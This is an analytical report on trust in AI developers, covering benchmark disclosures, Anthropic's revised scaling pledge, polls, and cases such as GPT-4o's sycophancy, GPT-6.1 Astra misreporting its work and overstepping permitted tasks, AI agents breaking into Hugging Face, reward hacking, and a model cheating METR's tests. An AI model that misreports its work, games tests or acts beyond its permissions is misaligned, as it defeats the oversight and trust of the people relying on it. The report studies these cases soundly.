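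Many readers missed the footnote. TNW admits that its own launch coverage repeated the comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% without the caveat, and if technology journalists overlooked it, the general public was unlikely to notice it. TNW also points out that OpenAI was not hiding anything, since any software developer can use the same memory features. The comparison misled people, but the footnote counts against calling it deception. Still, OpenAI had explained only weeks earlier how much these settings could change a score, so it had good reason to expect that the comparison would mislead.

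People could correct this mistake within days because ARC Prize, an independent organisation, owned the test and published both results on launch day. It also said it was not claiming that Astra had reached artificial general intelligence, the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Nobody outside OpenAI could have made a similar correction for the company's internal hallucination test.

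The independence of a test's owner can be in doubt. In late 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems on which earlier models scored below 2%. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had funded the test's development and had apparently told its maker, Epoch AI, to keep the funding secret until o3's unveiling. The score may have been accurate, but readers who thought Epoch AI had no ties to OpenAI lacked information they needed to judge the result.

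### What a promise reveals

Test scores describe an existing model, but a safety policy consists mostly of promises, which outsiders can't check in advance. A promise is evidence of a company's intentions only if a company that didn't plan to keep it would be reluctant to make it.

Suppose half of all companies would stop development if their models became too dangerous. If there is no penalty for breaking a promise to stop, the other half will make the promise too, for the good publicity, and the public can't use it to tell which companies are sincere. If a penalty deters four-fifths of the insincere companies from promising, the chance that a company is sincere, given that it promises, rises from 50% to 83%. An insincere company is deterred when the penalty, multiplied by the chance of being caught, exceeds what it gains by promising.

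A sincere company may also break its word later if keeping it would harm the company more than breaking it. Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is a well-known example of a changed promise. In the first version, from 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause development of more powerful models if it could not make them adequately safe. It dropped this pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

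Anthropic's main reason was competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while its competitors continued. The argument is that if the most careful company stops, less careful ones will set the pace of development. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also commits the company to publishing regular risk reports and a plan for improving its safety measures.

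Critics replied that the pledge had been valuable because it applied even when stopping was expensive. The newsletter Transformer headlined its article on the change "The end of voluntary pauses". Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, had seen a draft and found the change understandable. But he worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could increase gradually and never set off an alarm.

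Anthropic's argument about competition is plausible, but competition was foreseeable in 2023. Outsiders can't tell whether the company underestimated how far a pause would set it back or made a promise that it would keep only while doing so was easy. The new condition is also hard to check, because Anthropic itself judges whether it has a significant lead, and leads are short. In November 2026, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that the top position in one widely used ranking had changed hands "again this week", from Google to Anthropic. A company could go for years without a lead that it considered large enough to let it pause.

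Anthropic changed its pledge openly, which is more honest than breaking it secretly, and anyone who disliked the new policy could read it and object. But people who had trusted Anthropic because of the old pledge lost one reason to do so, and they have grounds to give its next promise less weight. Some may see the change as an integrity violation.

Although the company had dropped the pledge, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to slow the development of its most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). His promise followed several security breaches in the industry. It has the same weakness as the old pledge, because the main penalty for breaking it is damage to the company's reputation.

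### Outside evaluators and the law

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei also pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outside specialists who would work within the company. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said his company would do the same. Such evaluators could see unreleased models and test results that a company left out of a system card, so they could discover selective reporting that the public can only suspect.

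How much the public learns will depend on what evaluators are allowed to publish. If a company can edit their findings or end their access over findings it dislikes, their silence will be weak evidence that they found no problems. A useful contract would let evaluators report that the company had refused them information, even if they could not disclose what that information was.

Outside evaluators have more independence than embedded ones but less access. UA.News' *Моделі OpenAI й Anthropic рідше обходять систему оцінювання*, a Ukrainian report of a TechCrunch article, describes public tests by Gray Swan, a start-up that says it funds them itself and controls what it publishes. One test measured reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring to get a high mark without doing the task. In 25 scenarios, the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for two of Anthropic's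 models and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But Gray Swan lacks the access to a company's internal records that an embedded evaluator might have. It also has business ties, having developed 12 other safety tests with Nvidia.

On 29 September 2026, the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Claims Journal reports that they agreed to third-party safety assessments and stricter internal controls, in place of new federal rules. The accord is not legally binding, so a company that ignored it would risk only embarrassment. Several states and the European Union have passed laws that go further.

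| Measure | Starts | Legally binding? | What the public can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Pledged September 2026 | No | Whatever the evaluators are free to publish |
| White House accord | Signed September 2026 | No | Whatever the companies choose to release |
| California | January 2026 | Yes | Safety policies, a report on each new model, and yearly summaries of serious incidents |
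| New York | January 2027 | Yes | Safety policies, and what the state reports about the companies |
| Illinois | Annual audits from 2028 | Yes | Whether a company passed its audit, if the findings are public |
| European Union | August 2025 | Yes | A summary of the training data, while most safety documents go to regulators |

California's law places its main duties on companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety policy and follow it, so breaking a promise in it can now bring a legal penalty. They can still change the policy, as Anthropic did, but must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This ban would not cover OpenAI's comparison on ARC-AGI-3, which was about the model's capabilities rather than its risks.

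The penalties are small for companies of this size. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company above the threshold. The European Union can fine one up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. Judging by Bashir and colleagues' simulations, a $1 million fine is unlikely to deter a company that would lose months of sales by delaying a model.

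Some disclosures never reach the public directly. Developers must report serious incidents to California's emergency services office within 15 days, and New York will allow 72 hours. But California's office releases only anonymised summaries, so a citizen may learn that an incident happened without learning which company was responsible. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of a security flaw could help an attacker. Still, the public can't use the summaries to decide which developer deserves their trust, and has to trust the regulator to act on what it knows. California's protection for employees who report dangers may do more to inform the public, since it raises the chance that someone will expose a hidden fault.

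Audits come closest to the indirect evidence that O'Neill recommends. An auditor could examine the internal tests and correspondence that the man who asked about ibuprofen would need to see to know whom to blame. But an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own policy will pass a company that follows a weak one. Auditors may also be lenient with companies that pay them.

### Public support for independent standards

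A vast majority of Americans favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety benchmarks even if this slowed development, according to Claims Journal's account of a Quinnipiac University survey. In the survey, 91% thought it very or somewhat important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, 81% thought safety should come before innovation, and 74% said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies. Quinnipiac surveyed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September 2026, with a margin of error of 3.5 points.

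These answers fit Schneier's idea of social trust, and people in the Anthropic Public Record also trusted independent experts far more than AI companies. But the demand for outside checks does not prove that they would make people trust the companies or use their products more.

The question about benchmarks is more informative than the one about guardrails because it mentions a trade-off. Almost anyone can agree that guardrails are important without giving anything up, and the word covers everything from a warning label to a ban. Most respondents (69%) also agreed that it was important to stay ahead of China. Since 81% put safety before innovation, at least half wanted both. The poll does not show which they would choose if an independent test delayed an American model while a Chinese competitor went on sale. It also ended two days before the accord, so it can't show whether a voluntary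 promise of outside assessments would have satisfied the people who wanted independent ones.

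## Cases in which systems or companies were found to have misled people

Real cases are less controlled than experiments, in which researchers choose the deception and when participants learn of it. Users may notice that a system is misleading people before the company does, and the company may explain what happened only gradually. Pollsters have rarely measured trust in a company just before and just after a case, so the best-known cases of 2025 and 2026 are better evidence of how companies behave than of how the public reacts.

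### The flattering version of ChatGPT

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that, besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), the model also supported delusions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

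The fault came from training, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and the developer's software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's memory and data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

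A change in the weighting alone can cause this. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main signal gives a candid answer 8 and a flattering one 5, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. If the ratings count for a fifth of the total, the candid answer scores higher, 7.4 to 5.8. If they count for half, the flattering answer scores higher, 7 to 6.5, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

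OpenAI's checks before launch had a similar weakness. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with other people's, users seemed to like the update. But people tend to respond well to a model that flatters them. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, yet none of the tests before release measured it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI chose to go with the users' approval and released the update.

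OpenAI later wrote that it "didn't catch this before launch", although its own testers had caught part of the problem. Still, the company did not knowingly release a sycophantic model. It judged ambiguous evidence poorly and gave more weight to the evidence that supported releasing the product.

Users brought the problem to public attention. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle, so it hadn't announced the update, and its release notes contained little about it. By Sunday 27 April, it had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It published a short explanation on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May.

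The shorter explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much attention to short-term feedback and calls the model's answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". It does not mention the testers. The longer one discloses their doubts and the decision that let the flattery through. Users had exposed the flattery, which they could see in their own conversations, but they could not have learned of the testers' doubts by using ChatGPT. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) had criticised the shorter explanation as "relatively thin" but was delighted by the longer one, which he compared to the reports engineers write after a service breaks down. He is one expert reader, but his reaction fits White and Eiser's finding that people reward managers for openness.

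OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to announce even small updates, along with their known limitations. It also said it would treat hallucination, deception and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if users liked the model. Until then, it had mostly used its tests for hallucination and deception to track general progress.

Morning Consult's tracking of AI brands is the closest thing to a measure of the public's reaction. The average score was higher in October 2025 than at the start of that year, so the episode did not stop the industry's reputation from improving. OpenAI's own score fell slightly over the year to April 2026, but other news during that year could explain the fall. The update was fully available for only about three days, and many users may never have noticed it.

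### A special entry in a public ranking

In the same month, Meta benefited from people's preference for agreeable answers. The website LMArena ranks models by asking visitors to vote for the better of two models' answers. A version of Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick reached second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, this version was optimised for conversation and was not the one Meta had released. AI researchers accused the company of trying to manipulate the ranking.

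Meta disclosed that its entry was experimental by naming it "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", and LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out. But the name did not make clear that the result applied only to that version. Many people assumed it also applied to the model they could download, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. They noticed the difference when the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers that had won votes.

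LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, with their prompts, answers and votes. The special version consistently wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with many emoticons, which The Decoder (2025) took as a sign that Meta had tuned it for the ranking. In a statement reproduced on Willison's blog, LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. The site changed its rules and added the unmodified version to the ranking. Neowin reports that this version ranked below rivals that were months old.

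Meta knew which version it had entered, so this was not an honest mistake. When The Verge asked about it, the company replied that it experimented with all kinds of versions, and an executive denied that Meta had manipulated its scores. Outsiders can't establish whether Meta wanted people to confuse the two models, but it benefited from the confusion. OpenAI's table of ARC-AGI-3 scores later misled readers in a similar way. In both cases, the independent organisation that ran the test was able to correct the impression within days.

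LMArena's audience is mostly programmers and people who follow AI closely, and they had less reason to believe Meta's next ranking. The effect on everyone else is unknown. Many Americans distrusted Meta AI a year later, but that could be due to years of news about Facebook rather than the leaderboard.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that misreported its work

On 28 September 2026, about seventeen months after promising to block launches over deception, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor in internal tests. In some of them, it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back.

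Acting without authority and misleading the user are different faults. Suppose a woman asks an AI system to book her a train ticket for no more than £80. If it books one for £120 and tells her so, it has acted without authority, but she knows what happened and can cancel. If it books one for £75 and says it compared every train company when it looked at only one, it has stayed within its authority but misled her. If it spends £120 and reports £80, it has committed both faults, which is worse than either alone because it has exceeded her limit and kept her from noticing.

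Misreporting is a more serious problem for trust than overstepping permissions. People can give a system fewer permissions if it oversteps, but they often rely on its own reports to know whether it stayed within them.

It is less clear whether GPT-6.1 Astra deceived anyone in the strict sense. A model might falsely claim to have finished a job because raters in training rewarded reports that sounded complete, in which case the claim would serve an aim that training produced. It might also lose track of a long task and describe it wrongly, which would be an ordinary error. News reports use the word "deceptive" without describing evidence that would distinguish the two. OpenAI plans to investigate the cause of the decline, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

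The size of the problem is also hard to judge. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, but The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the Journal's report did not name them. A model can be twice as deceptive as its predecessor whether its rate of false reports rose from 0.1% to 0.2% or from 10% to 20%. The comparison also does not show that the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, had a clean record.

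Canceling a release is better evidence of a company's intentions than a promise, because it costs money. OpenAI withdrew this model a day before its annual developer conference, although it wrote better than GPT-6 Astra and was less likely to leave jobs unfinished. But outside pressure also made it unusually risky to release a model with known faults at that moment. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* mentions that a Senate subcommittee was due to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents that week and that Florida's attorney general had been suing OpenAI since June.

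OpenAI could present itself as vigilant because no customer had used GPT-6.1 Astra, and at least one journalist accepted that view. The Digital Trends writer would rather wait for an AI that is honest about its work. No poll shows how many people agreed with him, or how many saw only a headline containing "OpenAI" and "deceptive".

### When companies reported the security incidents of 2026

During 2026, several AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, got into other organisations' computers without permission. OpenAI regards GPT-6.1 Astra as a separate case, and the distinction is sound because an agent can break into a database without causing anyone to believe anything false. The break-in is evidence that the developer had poor control over its agent, which is a competence violation. The developer misleads people only if it finds out and stays silent or gives an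 incomplete account, so it matters when it found out and when it disclosed the break-in.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported an intrusion by "an autonomous AI agent system". The public still did not know whose agents they were when Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) covered the news on 20 July. OpenAI identified them as its own on 21 July.

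OpenAI apparently said nothing for eight days because it did not know that its agent was responsible for the break-in. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters investigation in The Straits Times, reports that OpenAI took several days to realise this and that the two companies first discussed it on or around 20 July. If so, OpenAI told the public within about a day of that conversation. People had good reason to doubt its supervision of its agents, but less reason to accuse it of concealment. Sources also told Reuters that OpenAI's systems had behaved strangely before the break-in. OpenAI said the report contained several inaccuracies but did not respond when Reuters asked what they were.

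Later discoveries made OpenAI's account look less complete. Its August incident report included one event from May, the theft of a Hugging Face user's digital credential. An independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, then found evidence that the agents had taken over two users' accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May. Other researchers thought this went beyond what OpenAI had described. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that an OpenAI spokesman responded that the company had disclosed the May event and had told Hugging Face privately about the new findings. It also reports that OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties had reported them.

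If a company discloses in good faith but its investigation misses something, outsiders can't tell whether it left the fact out or never found it. Each fact that someone else adds then makes the company's first report look selective. This is a reason for companies to list what they have not yet checked.

| Incident | Developer | When it happened | When others learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | OpenAI | 11–13 July | Hugging Face reported it on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its agents on 21 July |
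| Probing of Hugging Face | OpenAI | From 13 May | OpenAI reported part of it in August, and a researcher found more later |
| Access to Australia's Medicare portal | OpenAI | June | The Australian government learned of it on 10 September |
| Break-ins at three organisations | Anthropic | From April | Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July |

The gap in the Medicare case was between ten and fifteen weeks. The dates alone don't show whether OpenAI knew in June, and so withheld information that the government plainly needed about its public health insurance system, or found out in September, in which case the fault was again poor supervision.

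Anthropic is the clearest example of a company disclosing an incident before others exposed it. It announced that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. Judging by the Arizona experiments on the penalty for exposure, Anthropic probably lost less trust than if a victim had named it. But the disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's, when journalists and security researchers were looking for such incidents. Staying silent had become riskier, so even a company that cared only about its reputation might have come forward. Google, by contrast, confirmed an incident only after a press report.

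### What the polls recorded

American opinion of AI appeared to worsen after these events. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 39% of adults thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. This was the highest share since the pollsters first asked in March, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Only 11% thought the effect was positive.

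The rise may not be real. The poll had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of 3 points. If the August poll was about as precise, the margin of error for the difference between the two polls is about 4 points, so chance alone could produce a 3-point rise. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 36% to 39%, each poll would need about 4,100 people. Reuters and Ipsos do sometimes survey that many, as in their June poll of 4,531 people, described in CNA's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out*.

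The poll dates are a bigger problem. OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, so the August poll already included any immediate reaction. The September poll ended eight days before OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Comparing the two polls therefore misses the first effects of both events.

Other events between the two polls may also have worsened people's opinion of AI by September, and none of them was a case of a company misleading people. A researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned because he feared that AI could wipe out humanity, and another scientist there put the chance of this within a decade above 10%. The leaders of major AI companies called for slower development, and data centres had become an issue in the midterm elections.

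In the September poll, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. This question measures opinion of developers more directly than the question about society does, but a single result can't show a change. People were already uneasy before the summer. In June, 73% told Reuters and Ipsos they were worried about the increased use of AI, compared with 68% in 2023. The two questions differ, so the matching 73% figures are a coincidence, but they are evidence against the idea that the incidents created the unease.

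Fifty-five percent said it would be good to slow AI development, while 13% said it would be bad. Most respondents (69%) had followed the news that AI companies themselves were calling for a slowdown. Some of them may have favoured one because they believed Anthropic's chief executive, and others because they distrusted him, so support for a slowdown should not be read as distrust of developers.

Within two weeks, another poll found, by contrast, that views of AI had improved. Navigator Research surveyed Americans between 1 and 5 October, just after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra. In its report *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), 46% viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably, a net score of +1, up from −9 in September (42% favourable, 51% unfavourable).

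If each of these surveys had 1,000 respondents, chance could move the net score by about 8 points, so the 10-point rise probably reflects a real change. But it doesn't show that people liked AI better because OpenAI had been candid about a deceptive model. President Trump had hosted the heads of the AI companies at the White House two days before the survey began. Republicans' net score rose by 16 points, and if they made up about 40% of the sample, they account for more than 6 of the 10 points. Many may have followed the president's lead, although 59% of all respondents had heard little or nothing about his order to rename AI "Super Intelligence".

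Part of the rise may also have been a return to normal. Republicans' net score was +17 in December 2025, −1 in September and +15 in October. For men aged 55 and over, it went from +10 to −10 to +12. The warnings and incidents of the late summer may have frightened these groups for a few weeks, or the September sample may have included unusually many people who disliked AI. In that case, the next score would be higher even if nobody had changed their mind. A survey of 1,000 adults would include only about 180 older men, and chance could move the net score of a group that size by about 20 points.

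Comparing polls from different organisations would be even more misleading. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 57% of Americans called AI bad for society and 42% called it good in an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos. The gap between this 57% and the 39% in the Reuters poll does not show that opinion collapsed within weeks, because half of the Reuters respondents were unsure or gave no answer, while nearly everyone in the ABC poll chose a side. The share calling AI good was also almost four times the share calling it positive in the Reuters poll.

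The October polls partly reflect the summer's news. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, compared with 65% who saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. Even so, Navigator found that 56% of Americans used AI weekly, up seven points from December. Any loss of trust over those ten months was too small, or had too little to do with what people use AI for, to stop its use from growing.

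None of these polls measured trust in OpenAI before and after a disclosure, or included a comparison group that hadn't heard the news. A better design needs a substitute for that group, and economists found one in the car industry.

### Volkswagen's test-beating software

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test. The software ran the pollution controls fully only during the test, and on the road some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the excess emissions in road tests the year before. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year before it confessed, trying to pass off a violation of integrity as one of competence.

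Volkswagen's emissions cheating was a much clearer case of deception than any of the AI cases, because its engineers built software to defeat the test and the company hid it from regulators. Meta's entry in the LMArena ranking was similar in that the product people tested was not the one customers got. But Meta put "Experimental" in the name, broke no explicit rule and caused no harmful air pollution.

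Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023), in *Firms and Collective Reputation*, studied how the Volkswagen emissions scandal affected other German carmakers, such as BMW and Mercedes-Benz. They used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the changes in two groups over the same period. If, for example, German makers' sales fell by 10% while other makers' sales rose by 5%, the method would attribute a fall of about 15% to the scandal. This comparison cancels out anything that affected every maker equally, such as a recession or cheaper petrol, but the polls on AI include no such comparison.

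The method double-counts customers who move between the groups. If ten people buy a Lexus instead of a BMW, BMW loses ten sales and Lexus gains ten, so the gap grows by twenty. Bachmann and colleagues also estimated buyers' demand for different cars, an approach that can account for such switching. They found that the scandal lowered the value buyers placed on the other German makers' vehicles by an average of $2,057 and reduced those makers' annual sales by 34.6%.

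That second figure is an estimate of sales lost compared with a world without the scandal, so its exact size depends heavily on the statistical model. BMW's actual American sales fell by only about a tenth in 2016. Even a much smaller effect would be strong evidence of spillover, because car buyers were spending tens of thousands of dollars rather than rating Ezal, an imaginary assistant.

Some of those buyers may have been right to worry. Firms in the same country and industry share suppliers, engineers and habits, so one maker's cheating is some evidence that others cheat too. In 2020, the parent company of Mercedes-Benz agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle American claims that it had cheated on emissions tests for its diesel vehicles.

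People might group AI developers in the same way, as "American AI companies" or "Silicon Valley", and hold one company's deception against all of them. So far, the Axios Harris ranking suggests that people distinguish between AI developers more than car buyers distinguished between BMW and Volkswagen. Sales would also be a poorer guide to lost trust than they were for cars. A driver who had stopped trusting German engineering could buy a Toyota and give up very little, but an American who had stopped trusting every American AI company might well keep using the chatbot, with less trust, because the alternatives would be a Chinese model or none.

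## How specialists' confidence has changed

The public depends on specialists to find out whether an AI model misleads people, much as Volkswagen's customers needed them to discover the emissions cheating. Americans are far more likely to trust independent experts (43%) than AI companies to make decisions about AI. If specialists lost confidence in a developer, other people might too.

There is little evidence that specialists' doubts spread to the public. In an Opinium poll, some British adults said that warnings had put them off AI, but this is weak evidence because it relied on their own explanations. Expert optimism has clearly not spread. In a 2024 comparison, 56% of AI experts and 17% of the American public expected AI to be good for the country over the next 20 years. Perhaps doubt spreads more easily than optimism, as Slovic's asymmetry principle would suggest. Or perhaps most people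 have never heard what the average AI expert thinks, because the most alarmed experts get the most news coverage.

### What AI experts think of the companies

That comparison comes from *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a Pew Research Center report. Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts, whom it found among the authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences.

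| View | AI experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 53% | 62% |
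| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

The experts are far more enthusiastic about AI than the public but have almost as little confidence in the companies that make it. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to be good for the country and 55% had little or no confidence in companies, so at least 11% must have held both views. For these people, optimism about AI does not depend on trusting the companies. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told 80,000 Hours that experts and the public share doubts about both companies and government.

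Stanford HAI reports wide gaps on other subjects too, including medical care, where 84% of the experts and 44% of the public expected AI to do good. Experts also expect faster progress. In forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected, the median expert thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's estimate was 10%. (Stanford HAI's list of highlights puts the expert figure at 80%, but this looks like a misprint, since the same chapter gives the gap as 8.2 points.)

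Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies, compared with 39% of those in the private sector. The two groups had similar confidence in the government, so experts in industry are not simply more trusting in general. They may know the companies better, or they may be inclined to think well of their employers. People who distrust AI companies may also avoid working for them. Doubt was still common in the private sector, where one expert told Pew that responsibility did not necessarily play a large part in what companies decide to release and how quickly.

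The overall figure of 55% therefore depends on the mix of people who replied. With equal numbers from universities and industry, it would have been about 50%. Pew did not weight the experts' answers, because nobody knows the make-up of the whole profession, so the results describe only those who responded. The experts answered between August and October 2024, before OpenAI released the flattering version of ChatGPT and the security incidents of 2026. The survey is a useful baseline, but it can't show whether those events changed experts' minds.

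### Programmers who use AI and check it

Few programmers build AI models, but many use them for hours a day and can often tell when the output is wrong, because a faulty program crashes or gives a bad result. Most people who ask a chatbot for advice get no such feedback. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has asked about AI in its annual survey since 2023. It collected 30,903 responses from 169 countries for its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) between 23 June and 5 August, according to Libnanews' *Developers*.

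Stack Overflow's survey respondents are volunteers. Our World in Data notes that the company recruits them mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so they are not a random sample of programmers. Stack Overflow also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells its programming answers to AI companies as a way to make their products more trustworthy. It therefore gains from results such as the finding that 93% of respondents said it was at least somewhat important for AI to cite its sources.

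| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools | 62% | 79% | 83% |
| Have a favourable view of using them at work | 72% | 60% | 62% |
| Have an unfavourable view | 6% | 20% | 22% |

Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026) gives the 2024 figures. The figures for programmers' opinion of AI, which show a sharp drop in 2025 and little change since, even as use kept growing, may not be comparable because different groups of people probably answered the question. In 2025, nearly everyone who answered the question about use also gave an opinion, including the 16% who neither used AI nor planned to. In 2026, 17% of respondents used no AI tools, according to TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout*. About as many people answered the trust question that year as the opinion question, yet only 0.5% of them chose "not sure" or "I do not use AI tools",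 so most non-users must have skipped these questions or never seen them.

This could reverse the trend. If none of the non-users in 2025 had a favourable view, leaving them out would raise that year's figure from 60% to 71%. Among people who use AI or plan to, the favourable share might then have fallen by as much as 9 points in 2026 instead of rising by 2. If the 2024 question went only to users and likely users, the big drop in 2025 might not have happened.

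A fall in confidence in 2026 would not prove that the year's incidents caused it. The survey closed only two weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Employers may also have pushed reluctant people into using AI, which would lower the average opinion among users without anyone changing their mind. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) describes a smaller survey from April 2026, in which 37% used AI agents at work every day, up from 14% in 2025. Among senior executives, 50% used them daily, compared with 40% of programmers.

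Stack Overflow claims a dramatic recovery in trust, with more than 87% of respondents having some trust in AI's output, up from 31% the year before. The claim does not hold up, because the two surveys offered different answers. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) asked how much people trusted the accuracy of AI output, on a scale from "highly trust" to "highly distrust". On that scale, 33% trusted it and 46% distrusted it. In 2026, the 14,304 people who answered had these options instead:

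| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Someone who distrusted AI in 2025 could choose the first answer in 2026 without having changed their mind. People in the largest group rely on AI only where they can check it, as a careful person would with a tool that might be wrong, so they are not expressing trust by Mayer and colleagues' definition.

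Programmers mostly use AI where they can check it. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% of those who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they know well, while only 20% use it to deploy, run or repair live systems. Among people who use coding assistants or agents, 73% do so every day. Distrust may still limit some use. In Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), 47% of weekly users named lack of trust in the results as a barrier to learning with AI, compared with 38% of daily users.

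Checking takes time, however, and people skip it. Sonar surveyed more than 1,100 programmers who had used AI at work. According to @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026), 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. The low rate of checking is more worrying than the lack of full trust, since a sensible programmer would not fully trust a colleague's code either. But Sonar sells software that checks code, so it has a commercial interest in companies worrying about this. IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* reports that in a survey of 28,945 programmers by the software company JetBrains, 58% said they had to spend more time reviewing what AI produced.

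All of this is about the accuracy of a product. The most common complaint in 2025 was that AI gave answers that were "almost right, but not quite", which is a doubt about competence. A programmer can have that doubt about a coding assistant without having an opinion on whether OpenAI or Anthropic is honest.

### When a model cheats on the test

Programmers usually check code by running tests, but a model can sometimes pass the tests without doing the work. The testing organisation METR had this problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The result, published on 26 June (METR, 2026), illustrates how cheating changes what specialists will accept as evidence.

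METR's main measure of ability is the 50% time horizon. METR gives a model software tasks of different lengths, measured by the time a skilled person needs to complete them, and estimates the length at which the model would succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the measure does not show how long the model itself can keep running.

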